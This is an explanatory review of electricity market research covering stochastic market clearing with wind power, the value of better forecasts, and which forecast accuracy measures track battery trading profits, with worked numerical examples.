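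Conventional clearing has the opposite problem, since the wind farm pays for the expensive balancing and the flexible station collects the money. The balancing price is 200 dollars when the wind is weak and zero when it is strong, which averages 80 dollars, while the day-ahead price is 30. A wind farm free to choose its own bid would therefore want to sell much less than its mean output in the day-ahead auction. Under the other two methods, the average balancing price equals the day-ahead price of 30 dollars, so this incentive disappears.

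Improved clearing still depends on the operator's scenarios and requires solving the bilevel programme for every auction, so Morales and colleagues call for quicker ways to find a good wind schedule. The same group later worked on learning such schedules from data.

Europe has not adopted stochastic clearing. According to the *Cooptimisation Benefits Study* (2024) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, Europe currently buys balancing capacity separately from day-ahead energy, which is inefficient because both compete for the same power stations and power lines.

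### Costs as the share of wind grows

Morales González and colleagues then used the 24-node system, adapted from a standard test network, with 12 generating units, 34 lines and 2,000 MW of demand. They added two wind farms, with expected outputs of 90% and 70% of capacity, and drew 10,000 combinations of wind output, which they reduced to 100 scenarios. Load shedding cost $1,000 per MWh. They raised the capacity of both farms in steps and plotted the expected cost as the wind share (forecast wind output divided by demand) rose from 20% to 45%.

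The clearing method made little difference at the lower wind shares. With a correlation of 0.35 between the two farms, conventional clearing became clearly more expensive from a share of about 38%. With a correlation of 0.75, the share was about 33%, because farms that fall short together leave a larger gap. At high enough shares, adding wind capacity raised the total cost under conventional clearing, but never under the other two methods.

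At a wind share of 38%, four of the main flexible units each had a 71% to 81% chance of losing money under stochastic clearing. The losses averaged only 11 to 18 dollars, and occasional larger gains kept expected profits between 46 and 100 dollars. The same units' expected profits were 170 to 532 dollars under improved clearing and 360 to 725 dollars under conventional clearing.

A two-page companion letter makes the same point about the merit order, the auction's cheapest-first rule. Morales González, Zugno and colleagues (2014), in *Redefining the merit order of stochastic generation in forward markets*, argue that a wind farm's place in that order should depend on the expected cost of balancing its errors as well as on the cost of generating. Their example is similar to the small system above, with 200 MWh of demand and stations of 50, 100 and 100 MW at 10, 30 and 35 dollars. Wind output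 is either 60% below or 60% above the forecast, with equal probability. The letter shows the results as curves, and its data imply these average costs per hour:

| Wind share | Perfectly predictable wind (dollars) | Conventional clearing | Improved clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,250 | 5,250 | 5,250 |
| 10% | 4,550 | 4,586 | 4,562 |
| 15% | 4,200 | 4,254 | 4,218 |
| 20% | 3,850 | 4,480 | 4,112 |
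| 25% | 3,500 | 4,900 | 4,040 |

Under conventional clearing, more wind lowers the cost until wind's share reaches about 17%. Beyond that point, a shortfall exceeds the 20 MWh the flexible station can add, and each further MWh of expected wind raises the average cost by 42 dollars. More wind also displaces the flexible station in the schedule, so it has less output to cut when there is a surplus. Improved clearing accepts only part of the wind farm's offer. At a wind share of 25%, it schedules 20 of the 50 MWh and saves 860 dollars an hour.

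That gain depends heavily on the assumed cost of 200 dollars for load shedding and on having a single flexible station. At a share of 15%, where nobody loses power, improved clearing saves only 36 dollars.

The choice of clearing method also affects whether wind farms are worth building. In *Modeling the Impact of Imbalance Costs on Generating Expansion of Stochastic Units* (2014), a wind producer's balancing costs were $9.0 million under conventional clearing, about as much as it earned in the day-ahead market, and $2.4 million under stochastic clearing. Its profit was more than six times higher under stochastic clearing.

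### Does a better forecast lower the cost?

These comparisons hold the forecast fixed and change how the market uses it, so they do not measure the value of a more accurate forecast. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used the stochastic clearing model to estimate that value.

Schyska, von Bremen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the value of improved probabilistic power forecasts for power system applications*, used the 50 forecasts in the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts as wind scenarios for a simplified European power system. They corrected the ensemble with different statistical methods and compared the resulting costs. They measured skill with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Lower scores went with lower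 costs, and in a system with a high share of renewables the improvement cut balancing costs by 20%. The abstract gives the corresponding fall in CRPS as 175%, which is impossible because the score cannot go below zero. The study therefore supports a link between better forecasts and lower costs, but not an estimate of how much a given improvement in CRPS saves.

The group later measured the value of uncertainty information by simulating a five-node network with wind farms and gas turbines for the year 2021 (von Bremen, Schyska and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the value of probabilistic forecasts in power systems*). The system cost 2.72 euros per MWh under conventional clearing and 2.38 under stochastic clearing, and load shedding fell from 318 to 1.5 gigawatt-hours, out of a total demand of 140,000. Stochastic clearing scheduled more gas in advance, so the turbines were already running when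 the wind dropped suddenly. Under conventional clearing, they could not increase output fast enough.

At the model's top price of 200 euros per MWh, the avoided load shedding is worth about 0.45 euros per MWh of demand, more than the total saving of 0.34. Most of the benefit in this model therefore comes from a few emergencies, and it would shrink if the system had other ways to cover them. Bents, von Bremen and Schyska (2024), in *Using weather forecast uncertainty minimises electricity costs in low flexibility power systems*, similarly found that stochastic clearing was much cheaper only when the system had less than a certain amount of flexible capacity that could be turned up.

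An updated wind forecast closer to delivery is worth having only if it is better than the day-ahead forecast. When von Bremen, Bents and Schyska (2024), in *ProPower*, let the market clear again 15 minutes before delivery, an update even slightly worse than the day-ahead one was expensive. Overestimating the wind at that stage cost the most, because the premium for extra power was about five times the premium for cutting back. In their simulations with different mixes of power stations, updates brought large savings under conventional clearing and smaller ones under stochastic clearing, which already accounted for forecast errors.

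The forecast with the best skill does not always lead to the lowest cost. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compared IFS, the European Centre's forecasting system, with a model called Arches in a simple wind scheduling task with several shortfall penalties. Arches led to slightly lower costs overall. But at individual wind farms, its advantage in the decision task could differ from its advantage in CRPS, and these differences were larger three days ahead than one day ahead. Skill and cost can therefore be related across Schyska's European system as a whole even if they rank forecasts differently at a particular site with a particular penalty.

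### What battery papers mean by "Morales et al. (2013)"

Studies of battery trading sometimes trace their argument about accuracy and value back to "Morales et al. (2013)", which could mean either a textbook or an article on market clearing. In a talk on 4 December 2013, Pinson, a co-author of both, announced the textbook and cited the article as "2013, in press". The DLR researchers cite the article as 2014.

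In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, a study of battery trading in Germany and Switzerland, Falezza (2026) cites the textbook by Morales and four co-authors, as the reference list shows. The publisher released the e-book on 3 December 2013 with a 2014 copyright, so both years are in use. Falezza cites the book as foundational work on the value of forecasts and for the idea that stochastic optimisation can define that value formally. Both uses fit the book's contents, which the publisher describes as forecasting renewable output, clearing markets with a lot of it, and trading it.

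The third use is more doubtful. Falezza also cites the book, without a chapter or page, for the claim that a battery's best schedule depends on the order of future prices and not on their levels. The closest chapter by subject is Morales, Conejo and colleagues (2014), *Virtual Power Plants*, which covers running groups of small generators, flexible loads and storage units together. Its abstract does not mention the order of prices, and neither does the abstract of the market-clearing chapter or the publisher's description. The 429-page book may still contain such a passage, but without a page reference the claim has to rest on Falezza's own argument and simulations. The market-clearing article does not support the claim either, since its model contains no storage.

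## When a battery needs only the order of prices, and when it needs more

A battery owner earns money by buying electricity in cheap hours and selling it in expensive ones. Falezza claims that in intraday trading a price forecast only has to rank the hours correctly, because any change that keeps the prices in the same order leaves the battery's decisions the same. This holds for an idealised battery, but real batteries lose energy and wear out, and their owners trade under rules, so the size of the price differences can matter too, and sometimes the price level itself.

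### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

Kendall's tau compares the forecast with the actual prices for every pair of hours. A pair is in the right order if the hour with the higher forecast also had the higher price.

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

A perfect ranking gives 1, a fully reversed ranking gives −1, and a random one gives about 0. A day of 24 hourly prices has 276 pairs, and a day of 96 quarter-hourly prices has 4,560.

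Spearman's correlation replaces each price with its rank, from 1 for the cheapest, and then calculates the ordinary correlation between the forecast ranks and the actual ones. If no two prices are equal, this simplifies to

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of hours. Because it squares the differences, an hour that is far out of place counts much more than one that is off by a single rank.

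Suppose a day has four hours, and a lossless one-hour battery is empty at the start and end of the day. Its operator can buy 1 MWh in one hour and sell it in a later one.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | Tau | Spearman | Profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 30 | 34 | 66 | 70 | | | | 40 |
| Forecast A | 45 | 49 | 81 | 85 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Forecast B | 38 | 30 | 70 | 64 | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 32 |

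Forecast A is 15 euros too high in every hour, but the owner still buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4, which is the best possible trade. Forecast B's average error is only about a third of A's, but it reverses the order of the two cheap hours and of the two expensive ones, so the owner buys at 34 euros and sells at 66. Four of its six pairs of hours are in the right order and two are not, so its tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 1/3.

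### Why order is enough for an idealised battery

The order of prices alone determines the best schedule if the battery has no energy losses, no wear cost and no limit on cycles, and must end the day at a fixed charge level. The proof uses swaps, which buy a little more energy in one hour and the same amount less in another, counting selling less as buying more. A swap changes the profit by the price difference between the two hours times the amount moved, so whether it raises profit depends only on which hour has the higher price.

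If two schedules respect the battery's limits and end with the same charge, a series of swaps can turn the first into the second. Where the second schedule holds more energy than the first for a stretch of hours, a swap buys more at the start of the stretch and less at the end. Where it holds less, a swap does the opposite. Each swap moves the battery's power and charge only towards the second schedule, so the owner could make any one of them alone without breaking a limit.

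If the second schedule earns more, at least one of these swaps must raise the profit by itself. A schedule that no single permitted swap can improve is therefore the best one. Whether a swap raises the profit depends only on which of the two hours is cheaper, so two price lists with the same order have the same best schedules.

In the four-hour day, the schedule from forecast B earns 8 euros less than the best one. Buying in hour 1 instead of hour 2 would gain 4 euros, and selling in hour 4 instead of hour 3 would gain the other 4.

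Mukhi, Loho and Abate (2025), in *Exact Characterization of Aggregate Flexibility via Generalized Polymatroids*, prove a more general version for batteries, electric cars and other devices that can shift their consumption. They show that an operator can find the best schedule by going through the hours from cheapest to most expensive and having the device take as much energy as it can in each, without reducing what it takes in the cheaper ones. This procedure uses the prices only to put the hours in order.

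This argument doesn't hold for a battery with losses, because buying an extra MWh in one hour doesn't let it sell a whole extra MWh in another. Mukhi and colleagues point out an exception for devices that only consume power. An electric car that has to take on a fixed amount of energy by morning loses the same share of it whenever it charges, so its owner needs only the order of the prices.

### Wear costs and energy losses

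Wear costs make some price differences too small to be worth trading. Lange (2025), in *My research*, a note on battery trading in Britain, gives the example of a forecast that puts the most expensive half-hour of the day at 200 and the cheapest at 10, when the actual prices are 55 and 45. Despite these large errors, a battery that trades once a day still picks the right half-hours. Lange adds in a footnote that the price difference must also cover efficiency losses. The one-hour battery that Maciejowska and colleagues modelled also has operating costs of 23.26 euros per cycle, so it would lose 15.83 euros by following this forecast.

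The opposite mistake is to miss a profitable trade because the forecast price difference is too small. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, study the Indian day-ahead market, where a regulator caps prices. A trader who knows the cap might lower every forecast above it to the cap, which can only reduce the errors. In their example, the actual prices are 5 and 10, the forecasts are 7 and 14, the cap is 10, and a round trip costs 4. The original forecasts differ by 7, so the battery trades and earns 1. After the cut, the forecasts are 7 and 10, which differ by only 3, so the battery does not trade. The cut reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2 and keeps the two periods in the right order, but it eliminates the profit.

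Energy losses raise a different problem, because they make a trade's profit depend on the price level as well as the price difference. Suppose a battery has a round-trip efficiency of 85%. It can buy 1 MWh at 40 euros and sell 0.85 MWh at 50, which earns 2.50 euros. A forecast that is 20 euros too high in both hours gets the order and the price difference right, but it predicts prices of 60 and 70 euros. At those prices the sale would bring in 59.50 euros, so the trade would appear to lose 50 cents and the battery would stay idle.

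Mukherjee and Panda show that adding the same amount to every price has the same effect as raising the cost of buying by that amount times the share of energy lost. Here that is 20 × 0.15, or 3 euros per MWh bought. The effect is small for an efficient battery. With the battery of Maciejowska and colleagues, a forecast that is always 15 euros too high, like forecast A, raises the price difference needed to break even on a purchase at 40 euros from about 26.1 to 26.8 euros.

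A battery with losses therefore has a range of prices at which it should stay idle. Mukherjee and Panda describe this range using the value of a stored MWh, which depends on what the battery could still earn with it later in the day. Suppose this value is 60 euros, the battery loses 10% when charging and 10% when discharging, and each MWh bought or sold costs 5 euros in wear and fees. Charging is profitable only at prices below 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 49 euros, and discharging only above 60 ÷ 0.9 + 5 = 71.67 euros, so prices in two hours can differ by 20 euros without either hour being worth a trade. For a battery without losses or these costs, both thresholds are 60 euros and there is no idle range.

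At very negative prices, a battery can earn money by wasting energy, even if the price stays the same. If the price is −100 euros per MWh in two consecutive periods, an 85%-efficient battery receives 100 euros for taking 1 MWh and pays 85 to give back 0.85 MWh, earning 15 euros. At −20 euros it would earn only 3, which wear costs could easily exceed. With the costs that Mukherjee and Panda assume for Germany, wasting energy is profitable only when the price is below about −77 euros per MWh. An owner has to forecast the price level to know whether that will happen.

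Falezza's own battery does not meet the conditions for the claim that only the order of prices matters. It has a round-trip efficiency of about 90% and a wear cost of 4 euros per MWh. If it buys 1 MWh at 50 euros and sells what is left at 55, it receives 49.64 euros, a loss even before wear. If the selling price is 100 instead, the order is the same, but the battery earns about 40 euros before wear. Elsewhere Falezza says the decision depends "primarily" on order, which is easier to defend.

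### Cycle limits and the charge left at midnight

Many owners limit the number of cycles to protect the battery. Suppose the lossless one-hour battery may run only one cycle, the actual prices are 10, 50, −30 and 35, and the forecast is 10, 50, 0 and 35. Only the third price is wrong, and it is still the lowest, so tau is 1. According to the forecast, buying at 10 and selling at 50 earns 40 euros, and buying at 0 and selling at 35 earns 35, so the owner chooses the first trade. It earns 40 euros, but the second would have earned 65.

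The negative price isn't essential. Adding 30 euros to all eight numbers changes neither trade's profit.

Without the cycle limit, the owner would make both trades and earn 105 euros with either list of prices. With the limit, the swap argument fails because the owner can't add the second trade without cancelling the first. The owner has to know which trade has the larger price difference, and the order of the four prices doesn't show that.

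The timing of the hours matters too. If the cheapest hour had come before the most expensive, the owner would have bought in one and sold in the other, whatever the remaining prices were. Here the most expensive hour is hour 2 and the cheapest is hour 3, so the battery can't buy at the lowest price and then sell at the highest. If the battery had started the day full, the owner could have sold at 50 and refilled at −30, and would have chosen that trade with either list.

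Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, models a battery with losses and a daily energy limit. The model does not require the battery's charge to stay between empty and full, so the order of charging and discharging does not restrict the schedule. The paper proves that the best schedule in this case pairs the most expensive hour with the cheapest, the second most expensive with the second cheapest, and so on, until it reaches the energy limit or the price difference no longer covers the losses. To produce this schedule, a forecast must rank the hours correctly and identify which pairs are profitable.

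The prices 50, 54, 58 and 62 have the same order as 30, 34, 66 and 70 but call for different trades. At 85% efficiency, selling 1 MWh requires buying 1.18 MWh. With prices of 30, 34, 66 and 70, both the outer and inner pairs make money. With prices of 50, 54, 58 and 62, the outer pair earns 62 − 50 ÷ 0.85, or 3.18 euros per MWh sold, while the inner pair loses 5.53, so the owner should trade only the outer pair. Le Roux-Tardif notes that the result no longer holds when the battery's charge limits prevent a pairing, as with the prices 10, 50, −30 and 35.

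The last condition is that the final charge is fixed. Suppose instead that the battery starts empty, may end the day with any charge, and faces prices of 30, 70 and −10. The best schedule buys at 30, sells at 70 and is then paid 10 euros to fill up again, for a total of 50 euros. A forecast of 30, 70 and 2 has the same order, but the owner would not pay 2 euros for energy with no further use that day, and would earn only 40 euros. Mukhi and colleagues handle this case by adding a time step with a price of zero. The forecast must then also correctly predict whether each real price is above or below zero. An owner who expects to sell the leftover energy the next day would use its expected value instead of zero.

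### How much revenue the right order can earn

Le Roux-Tardif also tested how much these complications matter, using French day-ahead prices for 939 days between January 2024 and July 2026. The 1 MW test battery had a two-hour duration and 85% efficiency. It could run up to 1.5 cycles a day and had to start and end each day half full. With the true prices, it earned 61,100 euros per MW a year. Le Roux-Tardif then replaced each day's prices with their ranks on a scale from 0 to 100, so that every day had the same range. The battery still earned 59,700 euros, about 98% as much.

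That percentage makes the ranking look better than it is, because an owner who used only the average price for each month and hour would already have earned 47,500 euros. The ranking captured 90% of the remaining gap, and 91% for a four-hour battery. The test took the ranks from the true prices, so it measures the value of a perfect order, which no forecaster has. It also left out wear costs. With them, a battery that always expects the same price range would trade on days when it should stay idle, so the ranking would probably capture less.

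In another test, Le Roux-Tardif gave the battery the exact price for every period but swapped the day's lowest and highest prices. The battery's revenue fell by 53%, to 28,600 euros, far below what it would have earned using the average prices. The four-hour battery, which trades in more hours, lost about 31% of its revenue.

On a day with 24 hourly prices, tau is still 0.67 after this exchange, because only 45 of the 276 pairs are in the wrong order. With 96 quarter-hourly prices, tau is 0.92. The same mistake looks less serious on a finer time scale, although it still involves the two most important prices of the day.

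A forecast can also have a very bad tau without reducing profit. Suppose the cheapest of a day's 24 hours comes before the most expensive, and a forecast identifies both correctly but ranks the other 22 in reverse order. Its tau is −0.67, but a lossless one-hour battery with one cycle a day still earns the maximum profit. Tau gives every pair of hours the same weight, while the profit comes from the few hours with the lowest and highest prices.

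### Duration and the hours that count

To schedule one cycle, the operator of a one-hour battery needs to know only which hour is cheapest and which is most expensive, and the operator of a two-hour battery needs to know the two cheapest and the two most expensive. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, construct forecasts that are perfect for a one-hour battery even though their prices for the other hours are far from the actual ones. The same forecasts lead to poor schedules for two-hour and four-hour batteries. An owner who chose a forecast by its profit with a one-hour battery could therefore lose money after buying one with a longer duration.

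Precision at k covers only the cheapest and most expensive hours. It is the share of the k hours with the highest forecast prices that were actually among the k most expensive, and the same calculation applies to the cheapest hours. Hirsch and Ziel suggest setting k to the battery's duration times the number of cycles per day. In a market with 15-minute prices, a one-hour battery with one cycle per day needs the four cheapest and four most expensive periods, so k is 4.

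Suppose the actual prices of six hours are 20, 25, 40, 50, 75 and 80. Forecast D is 20, 48, 30, 70, 45 and 80, and forecast E is 25, 20, 40, 50, 80 and 75. Both batteries in the table are lossless, have a power of 1 MW and run one cycle. Each precision figure applies to both the cheapest and the most expensive hours.

| | Forecast D | Forecast E |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 13.8 | 3.3 |
| Tau | 0.60 | 0.73 |
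| Precision at 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Profit of a one-hour battery (maximum 60 euros) | 60 | 50 |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Profit of a two-hour battery (maximum 110 euros) | 70 | 110 |

Forecast D is better for the one-hour battery and forecast E for the two-hour battery. Precision at the matching k ranks them correctly in both cases, but tau and the MAE rank E higher regardless of duration.

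Precision counts hits, however, and doesn't measure profit. Forecast E has a precision of zero because it misses both the cheapest and the most expensive hour, but it picks the next best hours and captures 83% of the possible profit. A forecast that led the owner to buy at 50 would also have a precision of zero. Lange therefore divides the profit from trading in the forecast's cheapest and most expensive k hours by the profit from trading in the actual cheapest and most expensive k hours. At k = 1, this ratio is 80% for forecast B in the four-hour day, the same as the share of profit that the battery captured.

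Lange warns that physical limits can prevent the battery from using the best hours. On the day with prices of 10, 50, −30 and 35, the forecast identifies the cheapest and the most expensive hour, so the ratio is 100%. The battery captures only 62% of the possible profit, because the most expensive hour comes before the cheapest. Hirsch and Ziel partly deal with this by counting an expensive hour only if enough cheap hours come before it.

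Le Roux-Tardif proposes weighting each pair of hours in tau by its actual price difference. Reversing hours priced at 66 and 70 then lowers the score much less than reversing hours priced at 30 and 70. Forecast B scores 0.89 on this measure, compared with a tau of 0.33. The weighted score is closer to the 80% of profit the forecast captured, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. It still doesn't account for duration or timing, and Le Roux-Tardif offers it only as a candidate to report alongside a revenue calculation.

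The hours that longer-duration batteries depend on are also harder to identify. Hirsch and Ziel tested forecasts of German hourly prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. They measured how well the forecasts picked out the hours at each rank with the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities in which lower is better. One of their best models averaged 0.68 for the cheapest and most expensive hours, 0.73 for the two hours at each end of the ranking, and 0.78 for the four at each end. The most expensive hour was easier to predict (0.64) than the cheapest (0.73). But a battery may lose little money if the forecast mixes up two hours in the middle of the ranking whose prices are close.

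### When the price level matters

The examples so far assume that the owner's orders always go through. Traders can also set limit prices, and then whether they trade at all depends on the forecast level. In the four-hour day, suppose the owner will pay up to 5 euros more than the forecast price and accept up to 5 euros less. With forecast A, the owner bids up to 50 in hour 1 and asks for at least 80 in hour 4. The price in hour 4 is only 70, so the sale fails. If the two orders depend on each other, the battery earns nothing. If not, it ends the day with unsold energy. With forecast B, the owner bids up to 35 in hour 2 and asks for at least 65 in hour 3. Both orders succeed and earn 32 euros, so forecast B, with a tau of 0.33, now beats forecast A, with a tau of 1.

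Hirsch and Ziel examine strategies of this type, which set the buy limit at a high quantile of the price forecast and the sell limit at a low one. Whether the orders go through then depends on the price levels in the forecast.

Owners who can choose between markets also need more than the order of prices within each market. The owner in Lange's study can sell in five British auctions with different deadlines. If the forecasts for one auction are all 15 euros too high and those for another are exact, the hours within each auction are in the right order, but the owner may still sell in the wrong auction. The battery in Falezza's study divides its capacity between energy trading and reserve markets, which pay it for standing ready to help balance the grid. That choice requires an estimate of trading revenue in euros, which a ranking can't provide.

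The rule for each battery and market is then as follows.

| Battery or market | What the forecast has to get right |
|---|---|
| Electric car that has to buy a fixed amount of energy | Order |
| Battery without losses, wear costs or a cycle limit, and with a fixed final charge | Order |
| The same battery with a cycle limit | Order, if the cheapest hours come before the dearest; otherwise price differences |
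| Battery with wear costs | Order and price differences |
| Battery with energy losses | Order, price differences and, to a small extent, the price level |
| Battery with a free final charge | Order, including where the value of leftover energy falls among the prices |
| Trading with limit orders, at very negative prices or across several markets | Price levels |

A battery owner most needs forecasts of price differences when those differences barely cover the battery's costs, as in Germany in 2020, because the owner then has to decide whether to trade at all. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) gives one way to decide, in which the battery trades only if the forecast profit exceeds a set threshold.

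Maciejowska and colleagues had their battery trade every day, even at a loss. This made the order of prices matter more than it would for an owner who could leave the battery idle, so their comparison of seven accuracy measures with battery profit favours the measures based on order. Falezza's finding that intraday revenue levels off once tau reaches about 0.85 to 0.95 is also specific to a single one-hour battery.

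## Which accuracy measures track battery profits in the day-ahead market

Many companies buy their price forecasts and can only choose among those on offer, not change the models behind them. A company could simulate its battery's trades with each forecast and keep the one that earns the most. An accuracy measure that ranked the forecasts in the same order as their profits would save it that work. Researchers began looking for such a measure in studies of industrial plants, before grid batteries were common.

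### Rank correlation on a coal conveyor

Zareipour, Cañizares and Bhattacharya (2010), in *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors*, noted that nobody had studied what price forecast errors cost the people who use the forecasts. They scheduled two very different industrial plants using forecasts of the next day's prices, then compared the costs with those under a perfect forecast. According to Maciejowska and colleagues, the study showed that the usual accuracy measures are poor indicators of how useful a forecast is in practice.

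Mathaba, Xia and Zhang (2014), in *Analysing the economic benefit of electricity price forecast in industrial load scheduling*, proposed rank correlation instead. They studied a coal-conveying system with storage, which can move coal when electricity is cheap and run down its stock when electricity is expensive. They used three forecasting methods and two years of prices from PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States. Earlier results had suggested that the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the actual price, was a poor guide to savings. They found that the rank correlation between forecast and actual prices indicated savings better than MAPE or RMSE, and confirmed this with an artificial forecast.

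The order of prices mattered most, as expected for a plant that has to move a fixed amount of coal, much like the electric car that has to take on a fixed amount of energy by morning. The savings depended on how much prices varied, not on their average level. How well any measure could predict the savings also depended largely on how far the plant could respond to prices, because a conveyor that has to run in almost every hour follows nearly the same schedule whatever the forecast.

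Grimes, Ifrim and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing the impact of electricity price forecasting on energy cost-aware scheduling*, found that forecasts built only to minimise squared error did not lead to good schedules for large electricity consumers. Forecasts that optimised a combination of measures led to much better schedules.

### 192 forecasts of German prices

The most detailed comparison for batteries is by Maciejowska and colleagues. It first appeared in November 2025, then in *Energy Conversion and Management* in 2026. Some papers cite it under the name of Uniejewski, its corresponding author.

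They forecast the hourly German day-ahead prices for 2020 to 2024 with three types of model:

- ARX, a linear regression on recent prices, fuel and carbon prices, and the grid operators' forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output;
- NARX, a small neural network with the same inputs;
- LEAR, a regression that starts with far more inputs, including all 24 prices from three earlier days, and drops those that don't help.

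Each of the three types came in eight versions. A model predicted either the price itself or its deviation from the day's average, with or without a transformation that dampens price spikes. It had either separate coefficients for every hour or one "pooled" set for the whole day. Maciejowska and colleagues estimated every version on seven lengths of past data, from 56 days to four years, and used the average of the seven forecasts as an eighth, for a total of 192 forecasts.

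They used each forecast to schedule the one-hour and three-hour batteries described at the start. Each battery charged once and discharged once later the same day, in the hours the forecast favoured, and traded at the actual prices.

### Measures of shape and timing

Besides the RMSE and MAE, the study uses four measures:

- Cov-e describes how the errors in different hours vary together. It is the logarithm of the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, and lower is better.
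- Corr-f is Spearman's correlation between the forecast and actual prices of a day, averaged over all days.
- Min-max hour deviation (MHD) is the number of hours between the forecast and the actual cheapest hour, plus the same for the most expensive hour, averaged over all days.
- Min-max price deviation (MPD) replaces those hours with euros. It adds the price difference between the forecast and the actual cheapest hour to the same difference for the most expensive hour, and averages the sum over all days.

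Cov-e is the least intuitive of these measures. Suppose a day has only two hours and the RMSE is 10 euros in each. If the two errors are unrelated, the determinant of their covariance matrix is 10² × 10², or 10,000, and its logarithm is 9.2. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 10,000 − 90² = 1,900 and its logarithm is 7.5. A battery earns its money from the price difference between the two hours. Correlated errors tend to shift the whole price curve up or down, so the RMSE of that difference is only 4.5 euros, compared with 14.1 for unrelated errors.

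However, Cov-e does not depend on the sign of the correlation, because the correlation is squared in the determinant. A correlation of −0.9 also gives 7.5, although the RMSE of the price difference is then 19.5 euros. Cov-e is therefore a good measure for a battery only if errors in different hours usually have the same sign.

The same mistake in choosing hours can give the same MHD but a different MPD, depending on the prices. In the four-hour day with prices of 30, 34, 66 and 70, forecast B picks hours 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 4, so its MHD is 2 hours and its MPD is 8 euros. If the prices in hours 2 and 3 had been 31 and 69, the MHD would still be 2 hours but the MPD would be only 2 euros.

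### Correlations with profit

Maciejowska and colleagues calculated every forecast's average profit and its score on each measure over the first 365 days of the test period, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the profits and the scores. They repeated this until the end of 2024, moving the window forward a day at a time. The table shows the average correlations for the whole pool of 192 forecasts. The abstract mentions seven measures, but the results cover six. For every measure except Corr-f, a lower score is better, so a useful measure has a correlation close to −1.

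| Measure | One-hour battery (3 MW) | Three-hour battery (1 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Cov-e | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Corr-f | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| MHD | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| MPD | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The RMSE and MAE were poor guides to profit for both batteries, though slightly better for the three-hour one. Corr-f was also a better guide for the three-hour battery, which makes sense because that battery trades in six hours of the day and depends more on the overall shape of the price curve. MPD was a better guide for the one-hour battery because it uses only one cheap and one expensive hour. Falezza reports a similar contrast between Kendall's tau and the MAE in intraday trading.

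The relationship between accuracy and profit also differs by type of model. Among the ARX forecasts, the correlation between MAE and the one-hour battery's profit was −0.38. Among the LEAR forecasts it was −0.002, so a lower MAE did not go with a higher profit. The NARX forecasts were the most accurate group, but the profits from using them were about the same as with the others, or lower.

Pooled models, which use one set of coefficients for the whole day, earned the most. The paper describes them as more accurate too, but Maciejowska and colleagues state in slides on the same results that the pooled ARX and LEAR models had larger errors than the versions with separate coefficients for each hour. If the slides are right, a company that chose between those versions by RMSE would have picked the less profitable one. The pooled models may have earned more because separate coefficients give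 neighbouring hours different estimation errors, which can swap the order of their forecast prices, while shared coefficients move those forecasts together.

Two of the three researchers, Maciejowska and Uniejewski, had obtained similar results a year earlier in *Electricity price forecasting in BESS management* (2024). They compared 90 forecasts of German prices for a battery that lost 10% of the energy when charging and 10% when discharging, had no operating costs and could stay idle. The absolute correlation with profit was 0.23 for the RMSE, 0.02 for the MAE, 0.84 for the average daily correlation and 0.95 for a price-based measure like MPD. The pattern therefore holds under more than one set of battery assumptions, but this is not an independent replication because the market, much of the period and most of the model types are the same.

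### What a better choice is worth

The gap between the most and least profitable forecasts in the pool shows how much money was at stake.

| Year | One-hour battery (euros per MWh per day) | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.87 | 2.40 |
| 2021 | 9.94 | 4.38 |
| 2022 | 18.53 | 9.36 |
| 2023 | 7.90 | 5.04 |
| 2024 | 19.19 | 9.26 |

From 2021 to 2024, the one-hour battery earned 15% to 30% more with the best forecast than with the worst, and the three-hour battery earned 9% to 14% more. For a 3 MWh battery, the gap in 2024 was about 21,000 euros with a one-hour duration and about 10,000 euros with a three-hour duration. In 2020, the three-hour battery lost 1.73 euros per MWh per day with the worst forecast and earned 0.67 euros with the best.

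A company would gain less than this by using a good measure, because nobody would knowingly buy the worst forecast. In 2024 the best forecast earned only 8.20 euros a day more than the average of the pool for the one-hour battery, and a buyer cannot know the best forecast in advance. The study compares the measures with profits from the same 365 days, but a buyer has to choose a forecast on last year's figures and then trade next year. The study does not test whether a forecast with a good Corr-f or MPD in one year also earns more in the next. The revised abstract says only that adding such measures "may improve forecast selection", while the original called them more effective for choosing the best forecasts.

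### MPD is almost the lost profit itself

The high correlation for MPD is partly built in. If the cheapest hour comes before the most expensive, both in the forecast and in reality, the profit that the one-hour battery loses through a wrong forecast is

lost profit = 0.97 × (highest price − price in the forecast's most expensive hour) + (price in the forecast's cheapest hour − lowest price) ÷ 0.98

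MPD is the same sum without the factors for energy losses, and the operating costs cancel out because the battery runs one cycle every day. For forecast B in the four-hour day, MPD is 8 euros and the lost profit is 7.96 euros. The profit under perfect foresight is the same for all 192 forecasts, so ranking them by profit is equivalent to ranking them by lost profit. A correlation near −1 between MPD and profit is therefore expected.

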